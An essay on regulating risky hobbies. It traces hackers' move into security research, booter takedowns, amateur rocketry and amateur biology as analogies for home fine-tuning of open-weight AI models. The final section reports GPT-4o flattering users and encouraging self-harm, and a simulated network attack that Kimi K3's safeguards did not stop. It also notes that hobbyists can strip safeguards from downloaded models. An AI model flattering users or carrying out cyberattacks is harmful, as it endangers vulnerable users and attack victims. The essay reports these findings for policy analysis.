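Hackers became security researchers between the early 1990s and the early 2000s, when companies that had treated them as a menace began to hire them. Breaking into other people's computers remained a crime throughout. Hacking is a closer parallel to home fine-tuning than drug use is, because intruders mostly harm other people and their skills also have lawful uses. The hackers' history seems to support the view that acceptance works better than condemnation, but good wages, the threat of prison and growing older could each explain much of the change.

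The main scholarly account is Goerzen and Coleman's *Wearing Many Hats* (2022), which draws on dozens of interviews and on archives from the 1990s. They argue that hackers made themselves employable by negotiating norms for publishing security flaws and by changing their image through publicity stunts, work with journalists and the language of "hats". A white hat looks for flaws to fix them, a black hat exploits them, and a grey hat does some of both.

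### The 1983 scare and the 1990 raids

In the 1983 film *WarGames*, a teenager nearly starts a nuclear war by dialling into a military computer. That summer the FBI traced a group of young people in Milwaukee, known as the 414s, who had entered dozens of systems, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. A congressional committee watched a clip from the film before hearing from one of the group, 17-year-old Neal Patrick.

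Congress passed a narrow computer crime law in 1984 and a broader one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, in 1986. The 1986 Act made it a federal crime to enter certain government and financial computers without authorization, and later amendments extended it to almost any machine connected to the internet. It had no exception for someone who broke in to find a flaw and report it. Public disapproval went further than the law. Sensational news coverage made the word "hacker" sound criminal, according to Goerzen and Coleman in *From subversives to CEOs*, so the stigma also reached people who had only explored their own machines.

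In May 1990, the Secret Service and local police searched premises in more than a dozen American cities in Operation Sundevil, which mainly targeted the trade in stolen credit card numbers and telephone codes. Officers took about 40 computers and 23,000 floppy disks but made only a few arrests. Many of the computers ran bulletin boards, dial-in systems where hackers exchanged messages. System administrators often lurked on such boards to learn how to defend their users, so closing one could also deprive them of a source of information.

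The raids that year brought hackers some respectable allies. In March, in a separate case, agents searched Steve Jackson Games, a Texas publisher of role-playing games, and took the manuscript of a game about hackers, although they did not suspect the company of a crime. In July the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor and the writer John Perry Barlow helped found the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that supported the publisher's successful lawsuit against the Secret Service. The group defended the right to publish and run bulletin boards but did not claim a right to break into computers.

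The order of events fits poorly with the claim that condemnation drives people out of sight. Goerzen and Coleman's *Hacking Security* describes underground secret societies in the 1980s and dates the move towards openness to the mid-1990s, after a wave of arrests and growing hostility in the media. Some hackers then began to publish what they knew instead of keeping it secret. The arrests may not have caused this, since the internet was also making it much easier to publish, but the hostility didn't prevent it.

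### The quarrel over publishing flaws

According to CSO Magazine (2005), students, independent consultants and "reformed hackers" who privately reported flaws to companies in the early 1990s often got no reply. Companies that did respond often called the flaws "theoretical". The Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University published warnings, but these were usually too vague to help administrators test their systems.

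In November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list where anyone could describe a flaw in full. According to its welcome message, the list was for recognizing and preventing security holes, not for exploiting them. The first archived post filled in the details missing from a CERT warning, and a university mathematician thanked the sender for leaving out the "legal noise". People from NASA and universities wrote to the list alongside hackers with addresses such as crimelab.com. Chasin began moderating it in June 1995 because it received so many irrelevant messages. Moderation later helped keep out stolen credit card numbers and attack code with hidden malicious functions.

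Supporters of this practice, called full disclosure, argued that criminals already knew about many of the flaws, so publishing them mainly helped administrators and forced companies to act. Opponents replied that it armed attackers and amounted to extortion. In October 2001, Scott Culp of Microsoft published *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, which SecurityFocus' *The Realities of Disclosure* treats as a turning point towards limits on what researchers should release. In response to the charge that attacks had multiplied under full disclosure, *Anti hacking method of full disclosure under attack* points out that the number of connected computers had grown even faster. If so, the risk to each computer fell, but this can't show whether disclosure reduced the risk or kept it from falling further.

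Hackers also used public shame, mainly against Microsoft. In March 1997 the programmer Jeremy Allison released a tool that extracted scrambled passwords from Windows NT, which Microsoft marketed as secure. Microsoft denied this was a security flaw. That summer, Microsoft employees met three of the company's loudest critics for dinner in Las Vegas. One critic called the dinner a "good first effort", while another, Peiter "Mudge" Zatko, said he had nearly walked out. Zatko belonged to the L0pht, a Boston group that published its own password-cracking tool. In 1998 another group, the Cult of the Dead Cow, released Back Orifice, which let even unskilled people control a Windows computer remotely, with or without its owner's consent.

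In May 1998 seven members of the L0pht testified to a Senate committee under their hacker names and said they could make the internet unusable within half an hour. Two years later the group merged with a new security company, @stake. *The Other Side Of The Story* (Koch, 2000) reported that by September 2000 Zatko, one of the seven, was a vice president there and had advised the White House. In 2002 Bill Gates declared security Microsoft's highest priority, and the company later hired hackers, including Window Snyder, who started a conference to bring hackers together with Microsoft's engineers.

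The campaign shows that public pressure can improve behaviour when the target is a company with customers to lose and the means to fix the problem. But the improvement took about five years, and the tools that embarrassed Microsoft were also useful to criminals. Nobody measured how much harm those tools did in that time.

### How coordinated disclosure works

By the early 2000s, hackers and software companies had begun to settle on a compromise, coordinated disclosure. In its usual modern form it has six steps:

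1. The researcher finds a flaw, ideally on their own equipment or within limits that the system's owner has published, and goes no further than is necessary to prove it.
2. The researcher privately tells the company which product has the flaw, how to reproduce it and what an attacker could do with it. If the company does not answer, a coordinator such as CERT can pass on the report.
3. The company confirms that it has received the report, reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is.
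4. The two sides agree on a date for publication. CERT normally allows 45 days, and Project Zero, a research team at Google, allows 90.
5. The company writes, tests and releases a fix.
6. The researcher and the company publish the details, usually with credit to the researcher. If the company has missed the deadline without good reason, the researcher can publish anyway.

The final step preserves some of the threat that made full disclosure work. Without that step, a company could keep a flaw secret indefinitely by promising to work on it.

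Coordinated disclosure offers hobbyists much of what the underground had offered: a difficult puzzle, an audience and a reputation. It also lets them put their own names to their work. One hacker told Goerzen and Coleman that he had begun using his given name because he wanted a career in the industry and credit for his work. But coordinated disclosure was only a norm, so a researcher who followed every step could still be sued or prosecuted if the company was angry enough.

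It also depends on someone being able to fix the flaw. As customers install the patch, the published details become less useful to attackers. Nobody can fix the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a hobbyist who reports how to strip its safeguards can help the developer only with the next version.

### Payment for finding flaws

Bug bounties are payments to outsiders who report flaws. Netscape offered them for its web browser in 1995, but they became common only after Google started a large programme in 2010, and Microsoft did not follow until 2013. By then many hackers had been working in the industry for a decade. Bounties therefore can't explain how hackers first went from suspects to researchers, although they opened paid work to people who had no job in security and lived far from the companies.

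The United States Department of Defense ran its first bounty, Hack the Pentagon, in April and May 2016. More than 1,400 people registered to test some of its public websites, and about 250 of them submitted at least one report. They found 138 valid flaws, for which the department paid about $75,000, or roughly $540 per flaw. The department kept sensitive systems off limits and required background checks before payment. In November it opened a permanent channel for anyone to report flaws in its public websites. It did not pay for these reports, but it promised not to pursue people who followed the rules.

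Payment also attracted people whose motives others doubted. In a 2000 column for USENIX, an association of computing professionals, Marcus Ranum wrote that former black hats had gone legitimate mainly because they could "make a ton of money" doing much the same things as before. Ranum was an outsider guessing at their motives, but his claim doesn't contradict the case for giving hackers a lawful outlet. Someone who tests a bank's network with permission does less harm than someone who breaks into it, even if both care only about money.

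### Legal protection

The law changed much later than employers did. In May 2022 the United States Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, who try to avoid harming anyone, and who use what they learn mainly to make such systems safer. Finding a flaw in order to extort the owner does not count as good faith. But a later administration could withdraw the policy, and it does not stop state prosecutors from bringing charges or companies from suing. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examines ten more recent state bills on advanced AI, none of which protects researchers who use AI to look for flaws.

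Portugal wrote its protection for security researchers into law. A decree published on December 4, 2025 contains a clause titled "Acts not punishable due to public interest in cybersecurity", and was due to take effect on April 3, 2026, according to Ciberia's *New Cybersecurity Law in Portugal*. Hackread's *New Portuguese Law Shields Ethical Hackers from Prosecution* explains that researchers must report what they find, including to the national cybersecurity centre. They must also respect data protection law and use proportionate methods. Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* reports that they must not seek economic advantage, whereas HackerOne's *A Safer Future for Security Research* describes a ban only on "improper" gain. The difference matters to researchers who live on bounties, and HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes, has an interest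 in the more generous reading.

The United Kingdom's *Computer Misuse Act* of 1990 forbids unauthorized access and has no specific defence for well-meant research. One supporter of reform told the UK Parliament that 71 percent of the threat researchers it surveyed in 2023 worried about breaking the Act by accident. Some British firms already route sensitive work through countries with clearer laws, according to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*. This displaces lawful work that the authorities want to encourage.

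Security Minister Dan Jarvis promised a legal defence for researchers in December 2025, and the government included reform in its plans for a National Security Bill in May 2026. DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) notes that the same reform would give police new powers, including a "Cyber Crime Risk Order". People briefed on the proposals told The Record that the defence would cover only scanning of systems connected to the internet, and that researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, before confirming it was real. System owners usually want that confirmation before they act. Only British nationals with a particular accreditation would qualify, which would exclude most hobbyists. About 300 people held the accreditation, or 0.4 percent of a workforce of nearly 70,000.

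Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the government, objected that such a requirement would "criminalise the individual, not the act". The government reportedly fears that a broader defence would give criminals legal cover. Industry groups, which want the reform, reply that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive laws and have not reported trouble prosecuting cybercriminals. The Home Office said in May 2026 that it was still refining the proposal.

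### Arrests, takedowns and warnings

The best measurements of how young offenders respond to pressure come from studies of booters, which are attack-for-hire websites. A month's access typically costs $10 to $20, using the sites takes little skill, and police believe that most customers are minors. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used decoy machines to count weekly attacks and compared the totals with those expected from the season and the long-term trend. The table also includes the seizures of 2022 and 2023, whose effects *Assessing the Aftermath* measured in a similar way.

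| Action | Effect on attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Hack Forums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% fewer | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the vDOS booter, December 2017 | 24% fewer | 3 weeks |
| British warning adverts, December 2017 to June 2018 | Growth in attacks on UK targets stopped | About 7 months |
| Takedown of Webstresser and arrests, April 2018 | 21% fewer | 3 weeks, after a two-week delay |
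| Sentencing over the Mirai attack software, October 2018 | 40% fewer | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% fewer | 10 weeks |
| Police seize 49 web addresses, December 2022 | 20–40% fewer | About 6 weeks at most |
| Police seize 13 web addresses, May 2023 | No significant change | None |

Court cases had the least consistent effects. The drop in attacks after the Mirai sentencing was the largest in the table, but other police action was under way at the time, and attacks did not fall significantly in France or Russia. The vDOS sentencing had no significant effect in the United States or Germany. Collier and colleagues think broad disruption that makes any working booter hard to find is more effective than punishing one operator or closing one site.

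The figures make the causes look more certain than they are. Collier and colleagues looked for unusual drops in attacks and then matched them to known events, which can credit an event with a drop it didn't cause. The events also overlap. During the 13 weeks credited to Hack Forums, police in a dozen countries arrested 34 people and cautioned 101 in a December 2016 operation against booter users. *DDoS Hide & Seek* found a smaller effect from the December 2018 seizures, possibly because it covered only a few months and did not adjust for seasonal variation.

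The adverts are the most interesting result for anyone who wants to discourage a hobby without punishing hobbyists. Britain's National Crime Agency paid Google to warn people in the UK who searched for booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, that these attacks are illegal. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds. Attacks had been rising during 2017 in both the UK (a trend slope of 3.2) and the United States (5.3). While the adverts ran, the slope rose to 6.8 in the United States and fell to −0.1 in the UK. Attacks on UK targets began to grow again a few months after the adverts ended.

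Collier and colleagues think the adverts mainly kept newcomers out, because booter users commonly believed the attacks were legal and did little harm. The adverts corrected that belief in private, before the person had done anything, and did not call anyone a criminal. In the terms used for home fine-tuning, they publicized a rule and applied almost no stigma. But the evidence comes from one campaign in one country, without random assignment. *Assessing the Aftermath* reports that later adverts elsewhere in Europe had mixed, short-term effects.

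Other measures did provoke people or drive them elsewhere. After Dutch police led the operation against Webstresser, attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146 percent for four weeks, apparently in revenge. When Hack Forums closed its booter section, a replacement forum attracted almost 800 members before closing in 2018, and much of the trade scattered to Discord and Telegram channels. The closure reduced attacks for about three months and permanently left the community without a central meeting place. Researchers could still read 52 of the Telegram channels, because sellers had to stay partly visible to attract customers.

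Cutting off payments seems to have displaced fewer people. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11 percent of vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. Some of the others may have moved to another booter rather than given up, and vDOS probably remained profitable. Still, the figure suggests that a small inconvenience can put off many casual customers.

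The operation that began in December 2022 was larger than any before it. Police seized the addresses of 48 booters, ran fake booters that warned anyone who registered, and posted on forums. Twenty-five of the 48 returned, half of them within 19 hours, but their new addresses drew 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the old ones had. Attacks fell but recovered within about six weeks, probably because customers found other services. The drop may have been partly seasonal, since attacks often fall around Christmas. All 11 booters seized in May 2023 came back, which fits the idea that the first wave had already removed the less committed operators.

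Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), by the researchers behind that study, argues that it would be a win if booters went from casual tools for teenagers to niche services for committed criminals. Under the break-even condition, total harm would fall only if enough customers quit, and the quick recovery in attacks suggests that too few did.

### Why hackers came into the open

Acceptance probably helped some hackers leave the underground, but a history of people who became professionals can't show how many others would have stopped anyway. Teenage hackers from 1983 were in their thirties by 2000, and most people who break the law when young stop as they get older. Goerzen and Coleman's interviews are much better evidence of how hackers won trust than of how much crime their new careers prevented.

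Demand for hackers' skills explains the timing better than a change in attitudes does. Companies started hiring in large numbers during the internet boom of the late 1990s, when many also feared that the year 2000 would crash their software. Governments also spent heavily on security after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Goerzen and Coleman accept that these events mattered, but doubt that employers would have trusted hackers without the reputation they had built on Bugtraq and in Washington. That seems right, because a boom in jobs doesn't determine who gets hired.

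The threat of punishment may have made those jobs more attractive. As Goerzen and Coleman put it, hackers could do research they loved "without the prospect of prison hanging over their heads". Intrusion was still illegal, so legalization can't explain the change. But the stigma weakened as employers and officials began to distinguish between knowing how to break into a computer and doing so without permission. A drop in offending would fit labeling theory, because the label had lost force, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that people had more to lose.

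Some hackers retreated into secrecy in the early 2000s in reaction to hacking's new respectability. The "anti-security" movement opposed publishing flaws, and many of its members argued that only the underground should know about them. Some encouraged others to break into the computers of white hats, who came to see being hacked as a rite of passage. A lawful outlet evidently did not appeal to everyone, especially not to people who valued being outsiders.

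Legitimate security work did not end criminal hacking either. Recorded booter attacks rose steadily through 2017 and 2018, when security work was well paid and bounties were common. Crime might have grown faster without these alternatives, but they suited only people with skills to sell. One booter operator who quit after the 2022 seizures advertised for freelance work, listing half a dozen programming languages. A teenager who had paid $20 to knock a rival out of an online game had no such skills to offer an employer.

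## How did amateur rocketry become a hobby that polices itself?

Amateur rocketry became safer after 1957 mainly because companies began selling ready-made motors, so teenagers no longer had to mix their own fuel. Clubs, safety codes and helpful officials also contributed, and certification later brought much larger rockets under control. Any teenager with 25 cents could switch to a factory-made motor, whereas security jobs could draw in only hackers with skills to sell. The hobby's self-policing also depended on launch fields, dealers and insurance, which have no close equivalent in home fine-tuning.

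### Basement rockets after Sputnik

A few clubs were building rockets before the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. That June, Scientific American's *About the activities and the trials of amateur rocket experimenters* (1957) described their members as equally practised with explosive chemicals, differential equations and "irate policemen". Sputnik turned the pastime into a craze among teenage boys, most of whom had no club or instructions. Homer Hickam, who grew up in a West Virginia mining town, recalls in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Big Creek Missile Agency* that he and his friends based their first rocket on an illustration in Life magazine. Others took black powder from shotgun shells or fireworks, according to Logan, an engineer who reviewed a rocket manual of the period.

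Some amateur rocketeers were badly hurt. Brown (1958), in *These Rocketeers Play Safe*, described a 14-year-old in Texas who packed a water pipe with match heads and was permanently disfigured when it blew up. Two youngsters in New England nearly died of burns after a rocket they thought was dead reignited. TIME's *Science* described two other Texas teenagers who had minor injuries after a tube of zinc dust and sulphur exploded as they went back to look at it. In April 1958 the National Safety Council, an American accident-prevention group, called for an immediate ban on all amateur rocket construction. The Press (1958), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that the council's letter mentioned deaths, blindings and maimings, but gave no numbers itself.

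The most striking casualty figure comes from the National Association of Rocketry (NAR), the hobby's main American organization. In the mid-1960s, TIME's *Hobbies* reported the association's estimate that eight years earlier, homemade rockets had been "killing or maiming one out of every seven" children and laymen who mixed fuel and fired a rocket. The article gave no count of victims or builders, and the rate is hard to reconcile with its mention of "dozens" of people blinded or burned. At that rate, even a hundred victims would imply only 700 builders in the whole country, whereas Brown wrote of thousands.

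The association also had a reason to make homemade rockets sound deadly, since it existed to promote an alternative that one of its founders had been in the business of selling. The individual injuries are good evidence that mixing fuel at home was dangerous, but the one-in-seven figure is weak evidence of how dangerous it was, because newspapers report explosions and nobody counted the boys whose rockets fizzled.

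### Whether to stop them or teach them

The American Rocket Society, which represented professional rocket scientists and engineers, was "flatly opposed" to amateur rocketry, according to Science and Mechanics' *How and Where to Fire Rockets Safely* (1958). Connecticut banned the hobby, and the National Fire Protection Association, which writes model safety codes for governments to adopt, urged restrictive laws nationwide.

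The United States Army, by contrast, helped amateurs. At Fort Sill, Oklahoma, high school students fired rockets they had built while Army experts supervised, and Captain Bertrand Brinley ran a programme for amateurs in the First Army, which covered the north-eastern states. *"Rocket College" for Model Makers* (Levy, 1959) describes a seminar that Brinley opened at New York University, with college instructors to teach subjects such as nose cone design. The Army had its own interests in helping. The Army Field Artillery School promised young builders "the maximum degree of assistance" in the preface to its *Guide to Amateur Rocketry* (1963), and wrote that the nation would benefit from a generation that would soon be responsible for its scientific progress.

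The two camps overlapped. Some members of the American Rocket Society volunteered to guide teenagers despite the society's official position. One of them, Lieutenant Colonel Charles Parkin, designed a test stand for high school students in Virginia under a directive from the Secretary of Defense. Science and Mechanics itself warned that nobody should attempt rocketry without professional supervision, but then printed plans for a concrete launching pad.

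Brinley's *Rocket Manual for Amateurs* (1960) explained how to mix propellants, but its first chapter covered forming a society, finding adult advisers and getting permission from landowners and local authorities. According to Logan, both the manual and the Army programme assumed that teenagers would experiment with rockets anyway, so it was better to teach them to do it safely. Brinley wrote an open letter asking the American Rocket Society to change its position. He also advised club organizers never to make a rule "which you cannot enforce", however necessary it seemed.

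This is only the first step of the displacement argument, that people continue despite disapproval. Brinley, as Logan presents him, and the defenders of supervised clubs in the magazines of 1958 complained that teenagers were ignorant, not that a ban would drive rocket builders into hiding. The worst of the danger was already out of sight, because although neighbours could see and hear a launch, boys mixed and packed the fuel in basements and garages, in Brown's words "with or without parental permission". Brown did not report whether Connecticut's teenagers obeyed their state's ban, so that ban provides no test of displacement either.

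The supervised clubs had strict procedures. At the Pacific Rocket Society in California, a committee inspected every rocket two weeks before a launch and could open it to examine a "secret" fuel. On launch day, one member connected the igniter while everyone else took shelter. That member first removed a plug from the firing circuit and pocketed it, so nobody in the blockhouse could set off the rocket by mistake. These rules were mainly for safety, but members also had a selfish reason to stop one another's mistakes. Science and Mechanics noted that a rocket that caught fire in the launching rack could damage it, and then nobody else could fly that day.

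### A motor from a shop

In the 1950s, Orville Carlisle, a Nebraska shopkeeper who knew about fireworks, designed a small rocket with a replaceable motor. He contacted G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer who had written about safety. The Museum of Flight's *Inspiring Rockets* describes how a new company, Model Missiles, began to make kits and single-use motors from Carlisle's designs. Demand soon outgrew its production. Vernon Estes, whose father was in the fireworks business, offered to build a machine to make motors faster, and in 1959 he formed his own company, Estes Industries.

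The motor is a thick paper tube that the factory packs with pressed powder behind a narrow nozzle, so the user doesn't mix or pack anything. The user slides the motor into a light rocket, inserts an electric igniter, steps back and presses a switch. The powder burns for a second or two, a slower charge smoulders while the rocket coasts upwards, and a last small charge pushes out a parachute. The tube and the rocket are mostly paper, plastic and light wood, so if a motor does explode, "you get nothing but confetti", an official of the association told TIME.

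The hobby's rules changed along with the product. Stine's *Be Smart! Be Safe!* (1958) contained a 15-point code that still allowed homemade motors. Members promised to study in a library first, work under an adult's supervision, wear a face shield, avoid liquid fuels and the most sensitive chemicals, and fire by remote control. Stine explained the reason for each rule because "it does no good to tell somebody not to do something". When TIME visited NAR's eighth national meet, the association's code already required factory-made motors. NAR's *Sport Rocket Safety Handout* (2014) defines the hobby as one in which nobody is "required or allowed" to mix propellant.

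Many states gradually made the same distinction in their fireworks laws, which had covered any small rocket. They exempted factory-made model motors but continued to restrict homemade ones. Official approval of the factory-made motors also helped the association. According to NAR's *Safety Information*, the association tests and certifies motors to standards developed with the National Fire Protection Association and now has a vote on that body's committee on pyrotechnics.

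### Tolerance or a better product?

Three groups of fliers help to separate the effect of supervision from that of the motor.

| Group | Motors | Supervision | Safety record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backyard builders, late 1950s | Homemade | Little or none | Several serious injuries in press reports; rate unknown |
| Reaction Research Society, California, 1943–1958 | Homemade | Strict | No accidents with more than 300 rockets |
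| Buyers of model rocket kits since 1957 | Factory-made | Usually none beyond a printed code | Few serious injuries in over 500 million launches, by the association's account |

The Reaction Research Society shows that careful people could use homemade fuel without getting hurt, at least for a while. But with only 300 rockets, a record with no accidents would be unsurprising even if about one rocket in five hundred injured somebody. Most teenagers also had nothing like the society's 40-acre desert site, about 120 miles from Los Angeles. Stine's article has a photograph of a member of another group, the San Pedro Rocket Society, with a hand bandaged after an earlier misfire.

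Factory-made motors seem to have been safe without much supervision. TIME put the association's membership at 2,000 and Estes's annual sales at about $1.3 million. If half of that came from motors at 25 cents each, Estes alone sold about 2.6 million a year, or 1,300 for every member of the association. That may be too high, since 25 cents was the lowest price, but most buyers must have been children who belonged to no club and never met a safety officer. They received the association's code only as a sheet of paper in the box, so its oversight can't explain why so few of them were hurt.

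The safety record is not perfect. *Model rocket engine burn injuries*, by Lynch, Bellian and colleagues, found 18 burn injuries from model rocket sets in a federal database for 1975 to 1992, most often among children aged 11 to 15, and called for stricter regulation. The database covers only a sample of hospitals, so the national total must have been several times higher, but it would still be tiny compared with the number of launches. In 2015 a scout leader in California died after a falling rocket struck him in the face, which ended hobbyists' claim that no model rocket had ever killed anyone.

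Most of the improvement in safety probably came from factory-made motors, though nobody counted injuries well enough before and after their introduction to prove it. Some teenagers would also have lost interest once satellites became ordinary. In the break-even calculation, k was far below 1 for builders who switched to factory-made motors, whereas it was above 1 for OxyContin users who switched to heroin.

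Tolerance mattered because a ban on every kind of amateur rocket would have kept out the safe substitute motor along with the dangerous one. The Army's encouragement and the association's code also helped persuade officials that a child with a rocket was not necessarily a menace. But the association won this trust partly by condemning people who mixed their own fuel. In an online discussion, Scholl (1999), a flier who belonged to both the association and the Reaction Research Society, called Stine's warnings about "basement bombers" propaganda and asked its supporters not to "hang the Amateurs out to dry to save yourselves". The amateur clubs still survived in the open under their own rules.

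### Rockets too big for the rules

By the early 1980s some adults wanted to fly rockets far heavier than the association's limit of about a pound. Fliers who exceeded the limits lost the association's approval and insurance. They held their own launches, including an annual one they named Large and Dangerous Rocket Ships. Many joined the Tripoli Rocketry Association, which began in 1964 as a school science club in Pennsylvania and became a national body for high-power rocketry in the mid-1980s.

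These fliers had left an organization with rules for one that had none, much as the displacement argument predicts. But Tripoli wanted land, insurance and permission to use airspace, so it soon needed rules too. The older association also came to accept high-power rockets. In 1995 the National Fire Protection Association published a separate code for high-power rockets, and both groups now certify fliers under it.

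Certification depends on a motor's total impulse, which is its average thrust multiplied by its burning time. Motors are classed by letter, and each letter doubles the maximum impulse of the one before, from 10 newton-seconds for a C motor in a child's model to 10,240 for an M. Level 1 covers H and I motors. To earn it, a flier builds a rocket, launches it on such a motor in front of a certified witness and recovers it in a condition to fly again. Level 2 covers J to L motors and adds a written test. For Level 3, which covers M and above, experienced advisers review the design before the flight. Dealers may sell these motors only to people with the right certificate, so an uncertified flier has trouble getting the rocket's main component.

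The association's high-power code of 2012, reprinted in O'Reilly's *Appendix B. High-Power Rocket Safety Codes*, permits only certified commercial motors. Tripoli lets experienced members fly homemade ones at designated launches. Phoenix New Times' *LET'S DO LAUNCH* describes a postal worker, Dennis Lamothe, preparing a 350-pound rocket with three motors he had made in his Florida garage. Making motors at home, which had caused widespread alarm in 1958, had returned among adults in an organization that could refuse to let them launch.

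High-power rockets fail fairly often. In a safety presentation, NAR (2017) reported 523 failures in 6,169 flights, or about one in twelve. Exploding motors caused only 6 percent of the failures, about one flight in 200, which is further evidence for the value of factory production. About seven in ten failures involved the rocket's return, such as a parachute that did not open. The danger had shifted from the builder to the people underneath the rocket. NAR's *Safety in Sport Rocketry* (2018) gives the example of a 40-pound rocket descending under an open parachute at 30 feet per second, which carries about 760 joules of energy, roughly as much as a bullet from a .357 magnum revolver.

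### The explosives case

The federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives treated ammonium perchlorate composite, the usual propellant in high-power rockets, as an explosive. This rubbery mixture is similar to the solid fuel in the space shuttle's boosters. The bureau exempted motors with up to 62.5 grams of it, but people who wanted larger ones had to get a federal permit and follow storage rules. Tripoli and the National Association of Rocketry, by now allies, sued the bureau in 2000.

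The case depended on whether the propellant met the federal definition of an explosive, which is a material whose primary or common purpose is to function by explosion. The associations argued that their propellant merely burns. In 2006 an appeals court found that the bureau had not properly explained its decision, partly because it had no clear standard for how fast a material must burn to count as an explosive. In March 2009 Judge Reggie Walton of the federal district court in Washington threw out the classification. He ruled on whether the bureau had justified its rule, not on whether the rule made anyone safer. Fliers still needed certificates for large motors and clearance from the Federal Aviation Administration.

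The bureau's regulation seems to have pushed a few people toward unregulated fuels while it lasted. Westword's *5…4…3…2…1…HEADS UP* reported that a few hundred amateurs were building rockets that used liquid fuels or hybrids, which combine a solid fuel with a liquid or gas, and that the first attraction of these fuels was that nobody regulated them. The amateurs met mostly in "small, discreet clubs". Stine's code of 1958 had forbidden liquid fuels as too dangerous, so by that standard they had moved to something worse. Yet the clubs Westword named, the Reaction Research Society and the Pacific Rocket Society, had some of the strictest procedures in the hobby. A discreet club with a blockhouse and an inspection committee may well be safer than a more visible group without them.

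### Amateur biology and the FBI

Official attitudes toward amateur biologists changed faster. In May 2004 Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, New York, called for help after his wife died in her sleep of heart failure. Police noticed Petri dishes and laboratory equipment, which he used in artworks about biotechnology, and called the FBI. Agents searched the house in protective suits and detained him. His bacteria were harmless, but prosecutors charged Kurtz and Robert Ferrell, the geneticist who had obtained them for him, with mail and wire fraud. A judge dismissed the charges against Kurtz in 2008, after Ferrell pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

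Home and community biology grew quickly from about that time, and the FBI chose to get to know the amateurs involved. Agents from its Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate attended student competitions, visited shared laboratories and, in 2012, brought amateurs from several countries to a workshop in California. They told amateurs whom to call if somebody behaved suspiciously, though some disliked the idea of becoming informants. This policy relies on amateurs seeing risky work and reporting it. A member of a shared laboratory is likely to notice a dangerous project before any agent does, but may keep quiet if the last person to attract the FBI's attention was prosecuted.

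The outreach improved contact, but nobody can say whether it prevented harm, because there was no known attack by an amateur biologist before it began. Amateurs also lacked easy access to the most dangerous materials, because American law restricts who may hold the worst pathogens and many companies that make DNA to order check what customers ask for. As in rocketry, the authorities could be friendly partly because they controlled access to an ingredient.

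### What model hobbyists lack

Rocket fliers need a field, and its owner, often a school or a parks department, usually insists on insurance. Members of the National Association of Rocketry (NAR) get $5 million of liability cover, so even someone who finds the safety code tiresome has a reason to join and obey it. At the field, a range safety officer can refuse to launch a rocket, and according to NAR, the launch's managers may not overrule the refusal. Fine-tuning a model at home requires no field, landowner's consent or insurance. A hub resembles a launch site in that it can inspect what people publish, but hobbyists can do the dangerous part without publishing anything.

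Dealers also get repeated chances to refuse a customer, because each rocket motor or reload of propellant works only once. A downloaded model works indefinitely, so its owner never has to return for another. Hobbyists who fine-tune models use the same graphics cards that people buy for video games, so a shop has no reason to ask for a certificate.

Hobbyists who fine-tune models could still form an association and write a safety code. But rocketry associations can enforce their codes because expelled members lose access to fields, insurance and large motors. Someone expelled from a fine-tuning association would lose little besides contact with other members. Rocketry accidents also affect the fliers themselves and their clubs. An exploding motor injures the builder or a friend, and the whole club can lose its field after an accident. When a fine-tuned model harms someone, the victim is usually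 a stranger, and the friends of the person who made it may never hear about it.

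## Which measures could reduce harm without driving hobbyists away?

The measures least likely to drive hobbyists away are precautions that developers take before releasing a model and laws against tools made for abuse, because neither requires anything of hobbyists such as illustrators and translators. What the developer releases matters a lot because nobody can withhold a model that is already on a hobbyist's disk, whereas a rocketry association can refuse to let a member launch. Some people conclude that developers should not publish the weights of the most capable models.

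### The case for restriction

The first argument for restriction is that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two of OpenAI's models. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to the closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

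The irreversibility of a release matters most if the worst outcome is very bad. Suppose a million people each gain $200 from a model, or $200 million in all. If releasing it raised the chance of a $200 billion attack by one in a thousand, the expected loss would equal the entire benefit. Nobody knows the actual probability. Supporters of restriction see that uncertainty as a reason to delay release, because a developer can't take back a published model.

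Tests in 2026 made the danger of open models being used in cyberattacks less hypothetical. In July, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The previous best open model, GLM-5.2, averaged step 11, and the strongest American models averaged step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result applies to small, badly protected organizations that an attacker has already got into.

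Open models are only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a different index and put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

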